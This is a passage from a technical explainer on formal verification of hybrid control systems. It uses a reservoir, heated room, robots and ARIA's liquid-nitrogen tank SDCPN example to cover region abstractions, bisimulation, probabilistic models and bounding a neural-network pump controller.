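Once the boundaries are fixed, the modeller has to decide which events, drawn as arrows between regions, can happen. If the simulator's equations are available, a calculation at the boundary can often rule an event out. The plant cannot cross from one region to another if, everywhere on their shared boundary, its flow (the speed and direction of its change) points back into the first region.

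### Testing one boundary at a time

Suppose the reservoir's AI controller has to obey two rules. Below 5 m it must pump at least 1.2 metres per hour, and above 7 m it must pump nothing. Between those levels it may choose any rate. Demand still lowers the level by 0.5 to 1.0 metres per hour.

At 4 m, the water level rises by at least 0.2 metres an hour, even with the slowest permitted pumping and the highest demand. At 8 m, the pump is off, so the level falls by at least 0.5 metres an hour, even at the lowest demand. A level that is in the Normal region therefore cannot leave it.

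| Boundary | Net flow with any pump rate (m/h) | Net flow under the two rules (m/h) | Event left under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | −1.0 to +1.5 | +0.2 to +1.5 | Empty-risk to Low |
| 4 m | −1.0 to +1.5 | +0.2 to +1.5 | Low to Normal |
| 8 m | −1.0 to +1.5 | −1.0 to −0.5 | High to Normal |
| 9 m | −1.0 to +1.5 | −1.0 to −0.5 | Overflow-risk to High |

Without the rules, the water can cross each boundary in both directions, so the diagram needs eight arrows instead of four, including the two out of Normal. An overseer who relies on those two arrows being absent is assuming that the controller obeys the rules, and if the controller is a neural network, somebody has to prove that separately. The calculation also assumes that the pump responds at once.

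For a plant with several variables, the modeller describes the boundary by a function g of the state x that is negative inside the region, zero on the boundary and positive beyond it. The plant cannot leave through that boundary if

∇g(x) · f(x, u, d) < 0

for every x on the boundary, every action u the controller may take there and every disturbance d. The left-hand side is the rate at which g changes. For the lower edge of Normal, g is 4 − h and its rate of change is d − u, which is at most −0.2. If the worst case comes out as exactly zero, a cautious modeller keeps the arrow. When the exact worst case is too hard to compute, software can use an upper bound, which may leave a surplus arrow but never removes a real one.

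Many tools instead advance the plant in fixed time steps, which can miss a crossing. With hourly steps and no rules, water at 8.8 m could rise above 9 m and be back at 8.9 m before the next reading. Pruekprasert and Eberhart (2025), in *AP-observation Automata for Abstraction-based Verification of Continuous-time Systems (Extended Version)*, study what information is lost this way. For each step and each label, they record whether the label held throughout, only at the start, only at the end or not at all. A label that held at both ends but failed in between fits none of these categories, so they assume that this never happens and that the plant crosses at most one boundary per step.

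Short time slices prevent the water from crossing two different boundaries in one slice. The reservoir's closest boundaries are 1 metre apart and the water level changes by at most 1.5 metres an hour, so slices of less than 40 minutes are enough. Short slices alone would still allow the water to cross one boundary and come back, but the boundary test rules this out, because water that can only fall at 8 m cannot rise through 8 m and return.

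### What the diagram proves about the simulator

Computer scientists call the link between the two models a simulation relation, a term unrelated to running a simulator. The relation pairs each simulator state x with a region q that has the same label. Whenever x can move to x′, q must have a move to some region q′ paired with x′. Staying in the same region counts as a move. A region model is sound when pairing each state with the region it lies in gives a simulation relation.

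With a simulation relation, anything true of every path in the diagram is true of every run of the simulator, but the reverse does not follow. An arrow from High to Normal does not prove that the plant can get back to Normal from every state in High, so an overseer who relies on that arrow for recovery may be wrong.

A bisimulation also requires matching in the other direction. If the diagram has an arrow from q to q′, the system must be able to move from every state in q to some state in q′. Casagrande's survey *Hybrid Automata and Bisimulations* (2010) gives the standard result that two bisimilar systems satisfy the same formulas of CTL*, a logic for statements such as "this will never happen" or "from here, some run leads back to Normal". An overseer can then rely on the diagram to check whether the system can recover, as well as whether it can reach a dangerous state.

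The trolley from Matni and Oishi's work shows how a model can be sound without being a bisimulation. Suppose all states with a position between 4 and 5 form one region and only the brakes act on the trolley. From position 4, a trolley moving at speed 3 crosses the limit at 5, while one moving at speed 2 stops at about 4.7. The diagram needs an arrow across the limit for the faster trolley, although the slower one cannot follow it.

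The reservoir does better because it has only one variable. Without the two rules, the pump can raise or lower the water from any level, so each of the eight arrows is possible from everywhere in its region. Under the rules, the water always rises from Low and always falls from High, and each of the four remaining arrows is still possible from everywhere in its region. Both diagrams are bisimulations if one ignores how long each move takes.

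### Which plants have an exact finite model

A modeller whose diagram is sound but inexact can try to make it exact by splitting regions. The lecture slides *Discrete abstractions of hybrid systems for verification* (Pappas, 2003) give the procedure. Software looks for a region P in which some states can move to another region P′ and the rest cannot. It splits P into those two groups and searches again. If no such region remains, the result is a bisimulation.

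It may never run out. Pappas gives the example

dx₁/dt = 0.2x₁ + x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₁ + 0.2x₂,

whose solutions spiral outwards, growing by a factor of about 1.87 with each half turn. The starting regions are two stretches of the horizontal axis, from −4 to 0 and from 0 to 4, and everything else. A point at 3 is more than 4 from the centre when it next crosses the axis, and a point at 2 is not, so the software has to cut at about 2.13. That cut requires another at about 1.14 on the other side, then one at 0.61, and so on towards the centre for ever. A grid whose frequency swings wider and wider after a disturbance behaves like this.

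Some kinds of hybrid system always have an exact finite model. *Discrete Abstractions of Hybrid Systems* (Alur, Henzinger, Lafferriere and Pappas, 2000) sorts them into two families. In one, the modeller restricts the continuous motion, and in the other, the switching.

Timed systems have the simplest continuous motion, because every variable is a clock, all clocks run at the same rate, and a switch can only reset a clock to zero or leave it alone. Even these systems need many regions. Pappas's slides give an example with two clocks, where the value of one matters only up to 2 and the value of the other only up to 1. It needs 28 regions, because the model has to record which clock will reach its next whole number first.

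In a rectangular system, each variable can change at any rate within a fixed interval. In *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998) use the example of a water tank whose level falls by 2 to 4 centimetres a second or rises by 1 to 3, depending on a valve. They prove that software can always work out which states are reachable if the system never compares two variables with different rate intervals and assigns a variable a new value whenever that variable's interval changes. The finite model allows exactly the same sequences of events as the original. This is a weaker match than a bisimulation, which the splitting procedure may never produce.

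If a system breaks either condition, the problem becomes undecidable, meaning no program can solve it for every such system. Henzinger and colleagues show that adding one stopwatch to a timed system is enough to make the problem undecidable. A stopwatch is a variable that runs at rate 1 or stands still, like a meter that counts a pump's running hours. A program may still solve the problem for a particular plant, as with the reservoir, but nobody can guarantee this beforehand.

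The other family, called o-minimal systems, allows many more kinds of motion, including exponential decay, though not spirals. But every switch must set the continuous variables to values from a fixed set, regardless of their values before the switch. The thermostat in the heated room meets this condition because it always switches the heater at the same two temperatures. Two rooms with separate thermostats do not meet it, because when one heater switches, the other room may be at any temperature, and the switch does not reset it.

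Most plants fail for the same reason. Water does not jump to a new level when a pump starts, and stock does not move when a port closes. Casagrande defines multirate systems as those in which each variable has one constant rate whatever the mode, but his own example breaks this definition. In it, a pump keeps the water in a sump between 1 and 12 centimetres, and the level rises at 1 centimetre a second in some modes and falls at 2 in others.

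Casagrande concedes that few classes qualify, but argues that a particular model is more likely to have an exact finite version than the general theorems suggest. The difficulty comes largely from variables that can be divided ever more finely or grow without limit, and a thermostat never has to measure a millionth of a degree or a million degrees. This is a good argument for accepting a small error, but it does not help a modeller who needs to know now whether the splitting will stop.

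### Allowing a small error

An approximate bisimulation allows matched states to differ by up to a chosen distance ε. In *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for incrementally stable switched systems*, Girard, Pola and Tabuada (2008) require every move on either side to have a matching move on the other that keeps the two states within ε. For a temperature model with an ε of 0.5 °C, a proof that the model stays between 18.5 and 21.5 °C shows that the simulator stays between 18 and 22 °C at the moments being compared. If the model comes within 0.5 °C of a limit, the overseer learns only that the simulator may cross it.

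If a plant is incrementally stable and its states stay within bounds, it is possible to build a finite model of it to any precision chosen in advance. A plant is incrementally stable if two copies that start in different states and receive the same inputs converge. The heated room has this property. If one copy starts at 18 °C and another at 20 °C with the same heater schedule, the gap is multiplied by e^(−0.1) every hour, and after ten hours it is about 0.7 °C.

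This convergence offsets the rounding error of a finite model. Suppose the model moves in hourly steps and rounds each temperature by at most η. A gap of ε shrinks to 0.905ε in an hour, and rounding then adds at most η, so the gap stays within ε if η is at most 0.095ε. For an ε of 0.5 °C, the cells can be about 0.095 °C wide, and the range from 18 to 22 °C needs 42 or 43 of them. Software can easily search that many cells, but a person would gain little from reading a label on each.

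The reservoir is not incrementally stable, so the theorem does not apply. Two copies that start at 5 m and 6 m, with the same pumping and demand, stay 1 m apart forever, so rounding errors can accumulate. Warehouse stock has the same problem, as does anything else that only adds what comes in and subtracts what goes out. Feedback can make the copies converge, but then the guarantee depends on the controller again.

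### Removing spurious events

A modeller who cannot build an exact model can still remove the spurious events that matter, for example by choosing regions that carry the information needed to rule them out. In predicate abstraction, the modeller lists yes-or-no statements about the state, such as "the level is below 4 m", and treats all states with the same answers as one region. Software then checks, for each pair of regions, whether any state in the first can move to the second.

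The computer scientist Ashish Tiwari combined this with qualitative reasoning, which uses signs instead of exact values. For the reservoir, the model would record whether h − 4 is positive, zero or negative, and whether it is rising, steady or falling. A positive quantity can reach zero only while it is falling. So if the level always rises when it is below 5 m, software can delete the event from Normal to Low without solving the equation.

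However, signs alone are often not enough to tell whether the level will rise or fall. The pump adds water and the town takes it away, and one positive number minus another can be positive, negative or zero. The modeller has to add the statement "the pump rate exceeds demand". Recording whether the level is rising, steady or falling turns five regions into fifteen, and each further yes-or-no statement can double the number, so twenty statements can produce more than a million regions.

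Counterexample-guided refinement adds detail only where a false alarm shows that it is needed. Suppose a simpler controller replaces the one with two rules. It turns the pump on at its full rate of 2 metres per hour when the water level falls to 5 m, turns it off when the level rises to 7 m, and otherwise leaves the pump as it is. The water starts at 6 m, and the five regions record only its level.

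1. **Build the diagram.** The regions do not record whether the pump is on, so the software has to allow for both settings at every boundary. All eight arrows appear.
2. **Search for a path to harm.** The software finds one from Normal through High to Overflow-risk.
3. **Try to follow it in the equations.** From 6 m with the pump on, the level rises to 7 m, the pump stops and the level falls. No run follows the path, so it is a false alarm. If a run had followed it, the software would have reported a real danger and stopped.
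4. **Split regions to remove the path.** The software adds the pump setting to every region, which makes ten.
5. **Search again.** A path still leads from "Normal, pump on" to "High, pump on", because water at 8 m would rise if the pump were running. The equations rule this out too, since the pump stops at 7 m. The software cuts Normal at 7 m, which makes twelve regions, and no path to Overflow-risk remains.

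To rule out running dry, the software also has to cut Normal at 5 m, which makes fourteen regions in total. From the starting level, the system can reach only two of them, 5 to 7 m with the pump on and 5 to 7 m with the pump off.

These cuts make the proof possible, but they also make the diagram harder to read. "Normal, 5 to 7 m, pump on" is still a tolerable label, but an overseer would do nothing differently when the system moved from that region to "Normal, 5 to 7 m, pump off". In the trolley's case, the useful cut is a curve that combines position with the square of speed, and no everyday word describes the states on one side of it. Refinement may also continue forever, as the spiral shows, or run out of time and leave the overseer without an answer.

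The software can use the fourteen regions for the proof and show the overseer the original five, leaving out only arrows that the proof has ruled out. However, merging the regions can create paths that no run follows. Suppose the water never goes on to High after rising from Low to Normal, but sometimes reaches High when it starts in Normal. The merged diagram still has a path from Low through Normal to High.

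The starting level matters more. Suppose a fault leaves the water at 3 m with the pump off. The simpler controller starts the pump only when the level *falls to* 5 m, which can no longer happen, so the reservoir runs dry. A proof that assumes the water starts at 6 m doesn't cover this case. An overseer would see no arrow leaving Normal in either this controller's diagram or the two-rule controller's. But the two-rule controller runs the pump whenever the level is below 5 m, so the water recovers from 3 m. A diagram for overseers should therefore state the starting levels it assumes and include arrows for what can happen after a fault pushes the plant outside them.

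### Ten reservoirs

Ten reservoirs with five regions each have 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations of regions. If every reservoir can cross its boundaries in both directions, the joint diagram has more than 156 million arrows, even counting only moves in which one reservoir changes region. A computer can search a diagram of this size, but a person looking at one combination per second without stopping would take 113 days. Twenty reservoirs have about 95 trillion combinations, which are impractical even for a computer to list in full.

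If the ten reservoirs are identical and it does not matter which one is low, the modeller can record only how many are in each region, which leaves 1,001 combinations. This does not work if one of the reservoirs supplies a hospital.

Composition removes the need for a joint diagram. The modeller draws a five-region diagram for each reservoir, 50 regions in all, and proves each diagram correct under written assumptions about the rest of the network, such as the range of demand. If every component meets its guarantees, and these cover all the assumptions used in the other components' proofs, the separate proofs together hold for the whole network.

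The assumptions can fail when components are connected. Suppose reservoir B fills from reservoir A instead of from an outside source, and both have the same surface area. When B is below 5 m, its controller must pump at least 1.2 metres per hour from A. If A is at 4 m during this time, with its own pump at the full 2 metres per hour and its town using 1.0, its level falls by at least 0.2 metres per hour. The event from Normal to Low must then go back into A's diagram, even though A's pump, town and controller haven't changed.

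Changing the rules cannot fix this, because B can rise during peak demand only if it draws more than 1.0 metre per hour, and A can rise only if B draws less than that. The company needs a bigger pump, a second source or a cap on demand. Writing down what is assumed about each reservoir when modelling the other shows the conflict, which two separate five-box diagrams would not have shown.

The reasoning can also become circular when components depend on each other, with A safe because B behaves correctly and B safe because A does. To avoid this, the modeller has to show that neither can be the first to violate its guarantee, for example that A meets its guarantee for at least a little longer than B does. Even then, separate diagrams do not show how many reservoirs may be low at once. If the company has only two emergency tankers, the modeller needs another diagram that tracks the number of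 low reservoirs, built from the reservoirs' joint behaviour.

### Smaller models, and decisions carried back to the pump

Recent work tries to reduce the number of regions while keeping the proof. Robot arms have the same problem as water networks because every joint adds variables. *CSymPlan* (2026) describes state-space explosion as the main limitation of region-based control, and plans an arm's movements in a model with fewer dimensions than the full set of joints. The equivalent for ten reservoirs might be a single readable variable, their average level. But nine reservoirs at 6 m and one empty one average 5.4 m, which looks normal.

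*Abstraction Relations over Dynamical Systems* (Calbert, 2024) addresses a different source of growth, the uncertainty that rounding introduces. If we divide the reservoir into cells 1 metre wide and hold the pump at 1.0 metre per hour for an hour, the level rises by between 0 and 0.5 metres. A level that starts in the cell from 5 to 6 metres may therefore end the hour in that cell or the next one up. The model must include both outcomes, and the possibilities multiply over many steps.

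Calbert fixes this by letting the action depend on the exact state within the cell. If the pump rate is 0.75 + (5.5 − h), where h is the level at the start of the hour, the water ends the hour between 5.25 and 5.75 m, wherever in the cell it started and whatever the demand. The step now has only one outcome, so it is deterministic. Calbert also shapes cells to suit the plant and builds only those the task requires. This gives the overseer a smaller diagram, with no cells where the plant was not expected to go.

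*Robust Deterministic Abstractions for Supervising Discrete-Time Continuous Systems* (2024) describes a method that builds a deterministic model as complete as its settings allow, without trying to cover everything the plant can do. The method then uses the model to derive a policy for a supervisor, a program that restricts the controller's actions. Such a model can be small and easy to follow, but an event with no arrow in it may be one that the supervisor has to prevent. The overseer has to know this because the event becomes possible again if the supervisor is switched off.

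A finite model can also be used to choose actions, which must then be applied to the real plant. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, names reliably transferring properties from the finite model to the real system as a key challenge. Usually, software finds the cell that contains the plant's current state and applies the action chosen for that cell. *LLM-Enhanced Symbolic Control for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) does this with a uniform grid.

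Calbert relies on an alternating simulation relation, because an ordinary one does not separate what the controller can choose, such as the pump rate, from what it cannot, such as the town's demand. For every action the finite model offers in a region, the plant must have a corresponding action, and the finite model must include every outcome that action may have. Any controller that works in the finite model can then be turned into one that works on the plant. A stricter version, called a feedback refinement relation, lets the plant's controller act on the region without knowing the exact state. CSymPlan uses relations of this kind to extend its guarantees from the finite model to the arm.

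The reservoir's five labels are too coarse for this. A controller that receives only the label Normal has to use one pump rate for the whole region. No single rate is sure to keep the water in Normal, because the rate must be more than 1.0 metre per hour near 4 m and less than 0.5 near 8 m. Splitting Normal at 5 m and 7 m solves the problem. The pump rate must then be at least 1.2 metres per hour in the bottom band and zero in the top band, and it can take any value in the middle. The controller therefore needs seven bands to keep the water in Normal, although a person can check that it stays there with the original five labels. An AI controller can use the exact level and choose any rate when the water is between 5 and 7 m, while a simple filter enforces the rules for the top and bottom bands.

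The choice of action also affects how wrong the assumptions can be before the guarantee fails. *Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers* (2026) defines a margin for each region-action pair as the largest perturbation that keeps every possible successor inside a target set. In the reservoir's bottom band, pumping at 1.2 metres per hour tolerates less than 0.2 of demand beyond the assumed maximum, while pumping at the full 2.0 tolerates nearly 1.0. Both actions produce the same arrows, so an overseer could not see this difference by comparing the two diagrams.

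## Adding time and probability

An arrow in a region model means only that a crossing can happen. Suppose the reservoir's pump has failed and the water stands at 8 m. The diagram has a path from Normal through Low to Empty-risk, which would be the same if the water took six minutes to fall instead of six hours. The diagram would also be the same whether such pumps fail weekly or once in a century. An overseer deciding whether to keep a repair crew on call needs to know how soon the water could run low and how likely the pump is to fail.

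### Clocks and the time spent in a region

A modeller can represent how soon something could happen by adding a clock and giving each region a shortest and a longest stay. For the reservoir, these are the region's height divided by the fastest and slowest rates at which the water can fall. When the pump has failed, those rates are 1.0 and 0.5 metres per hour.

| Region | Water falls | Shortest stay | Longest stay |
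|---|---|---|---|
| High | from 9 to 8 m | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| Normal | from 8 to 4 m | 4 hours | 8 hours |
| Low | from 4 to 2 m | 2 hours | 4 hours |

Water at 8 m therefore reaches Empty-risk after 6 to 12 hours. If a crew can always get the pump running at full power within 3 hours, the overseer can also rule out the crossing from Normal to Low, a crossing that the plain diagram allows.

The bounds for Normal hold only if the water enters the region at 8 m with the pump already failed. If the pump fails when the water is at 4.1 m, the level may reach 4 m in six minutes. A bound that covers a failure anywhere in Normal has to run from 0 to 8 hours, which is too wide to be much help. Cutting Normal at 5 and 7 m narrows the bound, because water in the middle band takes between 1 and 6 hours to reach 4 m. So besides two extra numbers per region, the reader needs to know which event the time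 is measured from. If the town's demand could drop to zero at night, there would be no upper limit on how long the water stays in Normal.

### The memoryless error

The bounds do not show whether 4 hours is more likely than 8. The simplest model that attaches probabilities to crossings is a Markov chain, in which the chance of each crossing depends only on the present region. In the continuous-time version, each arrow has a rate, and the chance that the plant has crossed by time t is

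P(T ≤ t) = 1 − e^(−t/m),

where T is the time of the crossing and m is its mean. This is the exponential distribution. It is memoryless, meaning that however long the plant has been in the region, the expected wait is still m.

A modeller who takes the midpoint of 4 and 8 hours would set m to 6 for the failed pump. The table compares the result with the water's possible behaviour.

| Hours since the water was at 8 m | Memoryless chance that it has reached 4 m | True chance |
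|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 0 |
| 3 | 39% | 0 |
| 6 | 63% | depends on demand |
| 8 | 74% | 100% |
| 12 | 86% | 100% |

Three-quarters of the model's probability falls on impossible crossing times. The early errors cause false alarms. An overseer whose crew is 3 hours away would see a 39 per cent risk that the water will leave Normal before they arrive, when the actual risk is zero. The late errors are worse. If the crew needs 9 hours, the model gives a 22 per cent chance that the water will still be in Normal when they arrive, although it is certain to have left by then. After 7 hours without a crossing, the model still predicts an average wait of 6 more hours, although the water will cross within 1 hour.

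The error comes from applying the formula to a region. Water at 8 m and water at 4.1 m have the same label, so a model that uses only the label has to give them the same chance of crossing. The formula is reasonable for some other events, such as a pump failure that happens at random regardless of the pump's age.

Splitting the region restores some of the memory. If the modeller divides Normal into four 1-metre bands, each with a mean of 1.5 hours, the chance of reaching 4 m in the first hour drops from 15 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. The chance of reaching it in under 4 hours is still 28 per cent, and the overseer has four regions to read instead of one.

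In a semi-Markov process, the length of stay can follow any distribution, including one confined to 4 to 8 hours, so the modeller can keep Normal as a single state. But the length of a stay still doesn't depend on how the plant reached that state. If the water fell from 9 to 8 m in a single hour, demand was at its peak, and if the peak continues, the water will cross Normal in 4 hours. A semi-Markov model draws the length of the stay in Normal without taking into account how long the previous stay lasted.

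### Probabilities as ranges

A controller's choices also affect the probabilities. A Markov decision process represents this by giving each region a list of actions, such as pump settings, and each action its own set of probabilities for the next region. The difficulty is again that each probability has to serve for every state in the region. An interval Markov decision process, as *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (2026) defines it, has transition probabilities that lie within specified intervals instead of having fixed values.

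Suppose the reservoir's pump is off and each hour's demand is drawn independently and uniformly from 0.5 to 1.0 metres per hour. Water at 4.7 m drops below 4 m within the hour if demand exceeds 0.7, which has a probability of 0.6. At 4.8 m, the probability is 0.4. The probability of crossing into Low therefore ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 across a cell from 4.7 to 4.8 m. Across the whole of Normal, it ranges from 0 to 1, since water at 4 m is sure to cross and water at 8 m is sure not to.

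To get a guarantee from such ranges, software treats the plant as a game against an imaginary adversary. The controller picks an action, and the adversary then picks the worst probabilities that the ranges allow. Badings, Gracia and colleagues (2026), in *DARSY*, describe a tool that solves the game by repeating one calculation:

V_new(s) = max over actions a of min over μ of Σ μ(s′) V(s′).

Here V(s) is the guaranteed probability of reaching a goal from region s without first entering an unsafe region. It starts at 1 for goal regions and 0 for all others. The adversary chooses μ, a set of probabilities for the next region, within the ranges for s and a.

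The adversary's choice is easy to compute by hand. For example, an action might lead to Normal with a probability of 0.6 to 0.9, Low with 0.1 to 0.3 and Empty-risk with 0 to 0.1, where the values of V for these regions are 1, 0.9 and 0. The adversary must first give each region its minimum probability, which accounts for 0.7 of the total. It then puts as much of the remaining 0.3 as it can on the worst region, Empty-risk, which can take 0.1, and puts the other 0.2 on Low. The guaranteed probability is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.87.

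Nazeri, Badings and colleagues (2025) explain in *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* that, for every way of choosing actions in the finite model, some controller for the continuous system does at least as well as the worst case in the game. This extends the alternating simulation relation to systems that involve chance. When the ranges come from sampled simulator runs, as they do in both methods, the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence.

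The adversary may choose a different probability at each visit to a region, which can make the guarantee far too pessimistic. Suppose the water is in High with the pump off, and the goal is to return to Normal. Water just above 8 m is sure to be in Normal an hour later, while water at 9 m will still be in High. The model therefore gives High a range of 0 to 1 for the probability of reaching Normal in an hour, and an adversary who picks 0 every hour keeps the water in High forever. The guaranteed probability of recovery is zero, even though the clock bounds show that the water always leaves High within 2 hours. Splitting High at 8.5 m fixes this, because the water is then sure to leave the upper half in the first hour and the lower half in the second.

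Models of real plants need many more regions. In *Beyond Interval MDPs*, Gracia and Lahijanian (2025) measured the gap between the guaranteed lower and upper probabilities that a wheeled robot would reach a target and avoid obstacles. In a model with two variables, the average gap was 0.156 with 901 regions and 0.048 with 5,626. Most of the improvement had come by 2,026 regions, and the next increase, to 3,601, did not narrow the gap.

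A robot model with three variables did much worse. With 27,001 regions, the guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the robot's probability of success averaged 0.048 and 0.976. In simulation it succeeded 87 per cent of the time. An overseer who went by the lower bound would reject a controller that usually works, and could not find out why the bound was so low by inspecting that many regions.

Part of the slack arises because each probability range covers only one region. For example, a strong gust may be certain to push a robot into one of two neighbouring regions, but which one depends on where the robot started. Each region then gets a minimum probability of zero, so the adversary can act as if the gust led to neither. Gracia and Lahijanian assign a fixed probability to the pair and let the adversary choose only which of the two regions the robot enters. For the robot with three variables,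 this raised the average lower bound from 0.048 to 0.411 with the same regions.

Another way to save space is to store separate ranges for each quantity, as *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* does. For ten reservoirs with five regions each, an action taken in a given joint region needs 50 ranges instead of 9,765,625. The method assumes that once the present state and action are known, the next values of the quantities are independent. A heatwave that raises demand at all ten reservoirs at once breaks that assumption, unless the modeller includes the weather in the state.

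Even the five-region reservoir model becomes hard to read in this form, because with three pump settings it has up to 75 ranges, or 150 numbers. Badings and colleagues' example, a pendulum described by its angle and speed, uses a grid of 200 by 200 cells. Their software places a grid line at every edge of a labelled region, so a label such as "goal" or "unsafe" applies to a whole cell or not at all. A person can read those labels and the final probability, but has to trust the software for everything in between.

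### Continuous values inside discrete places

The methods so far discard the exact level and then try to make up for the loss. A stochastic dynamic coloured Petri net, or SDCPN, keeps it. A Petri net is a diagram with circles called places, boxes called transitions, and tokens that sit in the places. When a transition fires, it removes tokens from some places and puts tokens in others. In a coloured net, each token carries data, known as its colour. In an SDCPN, numbers in that data go on changing while the token stays where it is, according to

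dx = f(x) dt + σ(x) dB,

where x is the token's data, f gives its steady rate of change and σ(x) dB adds random jitter.

For the reservoir, the places could be the same regions with the pump's condition added, such as "Normal, pump failed". A single token carries the water level. If the token enters that place at 8 m, the level falls until it reaches 4 m, when a transition moves the token to "Low, pump failed". The memoryless error disappears because the token keeps track of the level. The diagram still looks like a region model, but each place now contains a simulation of the water level.

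Everdij and Blom distinguish three kinds of transition in the chapter that sets out the formal definition. A guard transition fires when a token's data reaches the boundary of a given set, such as 4 m. A delay transition fires after a random time, at a rate that may depend on the data, so it can represent a pump that fails more often as it wears. An immediate transition fires as soon as the tokens it needs are in place.

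The random jitter B is usually Brownian motion, which has no maximum speed. If the modeller uses it for the town's demand, a fall from 8 to 4 m in under 4 hours becomes very unlikely rather than impossible, so the shortest stay in the clock model is no longer a proven bound.

These nets come from work on air-traffic risk at the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory. Mid-air collisions are too rare to count in tests, and they depend on many aircraft, pilots and controllers acting at once. *Dynamically Coloured Petri Nets for Air Traffic Management Safety Purposes* (Everdij, Blom and Klompstra, 1997) used tokens with changing data but without the jitter. *Hybrid Petri Nets with Diffusion that have Into-Mappings* (Everdij and Blom, 2006) added the jitter and proved that SDCPNs and a broad class of stochastic processes can be translated into each other. Engineers can therefore build a model piece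 by piece as a net and have it analysed mathematically as a process. The model still has infinitely many states, so exhaustive search remains impossible.

### The gas tank

ARIA's *SDCPNs* (2026), published in its programme notebook on 3 September, builds such a model one feature at a time, using the example of a liquid nitrogen tank at a customer's site. A supplier owns the nitrogen, reads the level remotely and decides when to send a tanker. The customer draws nitrogen, and heat leaking through the walls boils some of it away. If the tank runs dry, the customer's production line stops. If it is too full, the pressure rises until a relief valve vents gas into the air.

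The first version is a plain Petri net without time. The tank holds up to 54 units and starts with 42. When the level falls to 15, the supplier orders a load of 12, with at most two loads on order at once, and the tanker delivers only if the tank has room. In this version the valve opens only when the tank is full, which can't happen because two loads on top of 15 units make only 39. A computer can prove that the valve never opens by listing every state of the net.

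In one variant, the supplier reorders after the customer has drawn 8 units and takes no account of boil-off. If enough nitrogen boils away, the tank is empty before the count reaches 8. The customer then cannot draw any more, so no order goes out and the line never restarts. This is a deadlock, a state in which nothing further can happen. A reader might well miss this fault and approve the rule, since the supplier delivers 12 units for every 8 drawn.

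The plain net shows that the deadlock is possible, but not how likely it is. In the next version, ARIA has the customer draw 0.80 units an hour on average while 0.16 boil off. At those rates, 1.6 units boil off for every 8 drawn, so each load more than covers the loss and the tank stays well supplied. But if the line shuts for a two-week holiday, a tank with 42 units boils dry in about 11 days without triggering an order, so the staff return to an empty tank that nobody will refill.

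That second version adds random delays and a second customer who shares the tanker, which creates a conflict that a single-customer diagram cannot show. Suppose the busy customer's tank falls to its reorder point, now 16 units, just as the tanker sets out for the other site. The tanker needs about 9 hours to get there, 4 to return and 6 to reach the busy customer. The total is about 19 hours, but 16 units last only about 17.

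However, the delays are memoryless, which ARIA warns makes journeys unrealistic. A trip with a mean of 6 hours has an 8 per cent chance of taking under half an hour and a 2 per cent chance of taking over a day. The model is also easy to misread. ARIA describes the tanker's first leg as having "up to 9 hours remaining", but 9 hours is the average time remaining, however long the tanker has been on the road, and there is no maximum.

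In the third version, each tanker token records which gas it carries, and a third customer needs oxygen. With two nitrogen tankers and one oxygen tanker, a nitrogen order has to wait if only the oxygen tanker is idle. ARIA reports that converting one nitrogen tanker to oxygen can eliminate the oxygen customer's shortages without enlarging the fleet. However, the diagram alone no longer shows why an order is stuck. Three tokens in the depot look alike, so the reader has to open each one and read the condition attached to the dispatch transition.

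The fourth version replaces the stack of unit tokens with one token whose level and pressure change continuously. When a tanker leaves, the model samples its journey time from a more realistic distribution and stores it as a countdown, which tracks how far the tanker has got. The supplier's plant also breaks down every 90 hours on average and takes 24 hours to restart. While it is down, deliveries come from further away and take almost twice as long. ARIA calls this the full SDCPN, although customers still draw gas at a constant rate and the weather never changes.

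By this stage, most of the model is in equations and token data. In ARIA's separate example of a truck fleet, each truck's token has 19 fields, so a person overseeing eight trucks would have 152 values to follow, even though the diagram still looks simple.

The fourth version also overturns a result from the first. Boil-off gas now builds up pressure above the liquid, and the valve opens whenever the pressure reaches 8 units, even if the tank is not full. Keeping the tank fuller prevents shortages but wastes more gas. The plain net's proof that venting cannot happen was correct for a model without pressure, but the plain net is unsound for the fourth version. To repair it, the modeller would have to allow venting at every liquid level where the pressure can reach 8 units, and finding those levels requires solving the equations that the plain net leaves out.

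## Putting the AI controller into the model

The reservoir's four-arrow diagram is sound only if the controller pumps at least 1.2 metres per hour when the level is below 5 m and nothing when it is above 7 m. Training a neural network to run the pump doesn't ensure that it follows those rules, so the same reservoir and demand can produce an arrow from Normal to Low under one network and not under another. A sound diagram may therefore become unsound when the network is changed.

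An engineer can deal with this by proving what the network does over each region, by building a controller that takes only one action in each region, or by leaving the network unproved and putting a checked program between it and the pump.

### Bounding a network over a region

To remove the arrow from Normal to Low, the engineer has to show that whenever the water is at 4 m, the network pumps faster than the town's maximum draw of 1.0 metre per hour. If the water level were the only input, running the network once at 4 m would be enough. But a real controller would probably also read the electricity price and a demand forecast, so there are infinitely many possible inputs with the water at 4 m. Verification software therefore bounds the network's output over a box of inputs at once.

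An invented network with one input shows how this works. Suppose that for levels h up to 5 m, its pump rate is

u = 1.9 − max(0, 0.4 + 0.6a − 1.5b), with a = max(0, h − 4) and b = max(0, h − 4.2).

Each "max(0, …)" is a common kind of neuron called a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. When the level is between 4 and 5 m, a ranges from 0 to 1 and b from 0 to 0.8. The crudest method lets a and b take any values in those ranges independently. The sum inside the last neuron then has a maximum of 1.0, when a is 1 and b is 0, which gives a pump rate between 0.9 and 1.9. With a demand of 1.0, the level could fall by up to 0.1 metres an hour, so the test fails and the arrow stays.

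No real water level gives those values, because a is 1 only at 5 m, where b is 0.8. The network's lowest pump rate in this band is 1.38, at 4.2 m. The bounds are too loose, so the software splits the band at 4.5 m and repeats the calculation. In the lower half, a is at most 0.5, the sum is at most 0.7, and the pump rate is between 1.2 and 1.9. These bounds show that water at 4 m rises by at least 0.2 metres an hour however much the town uses, so the engineer can delete the arrow.

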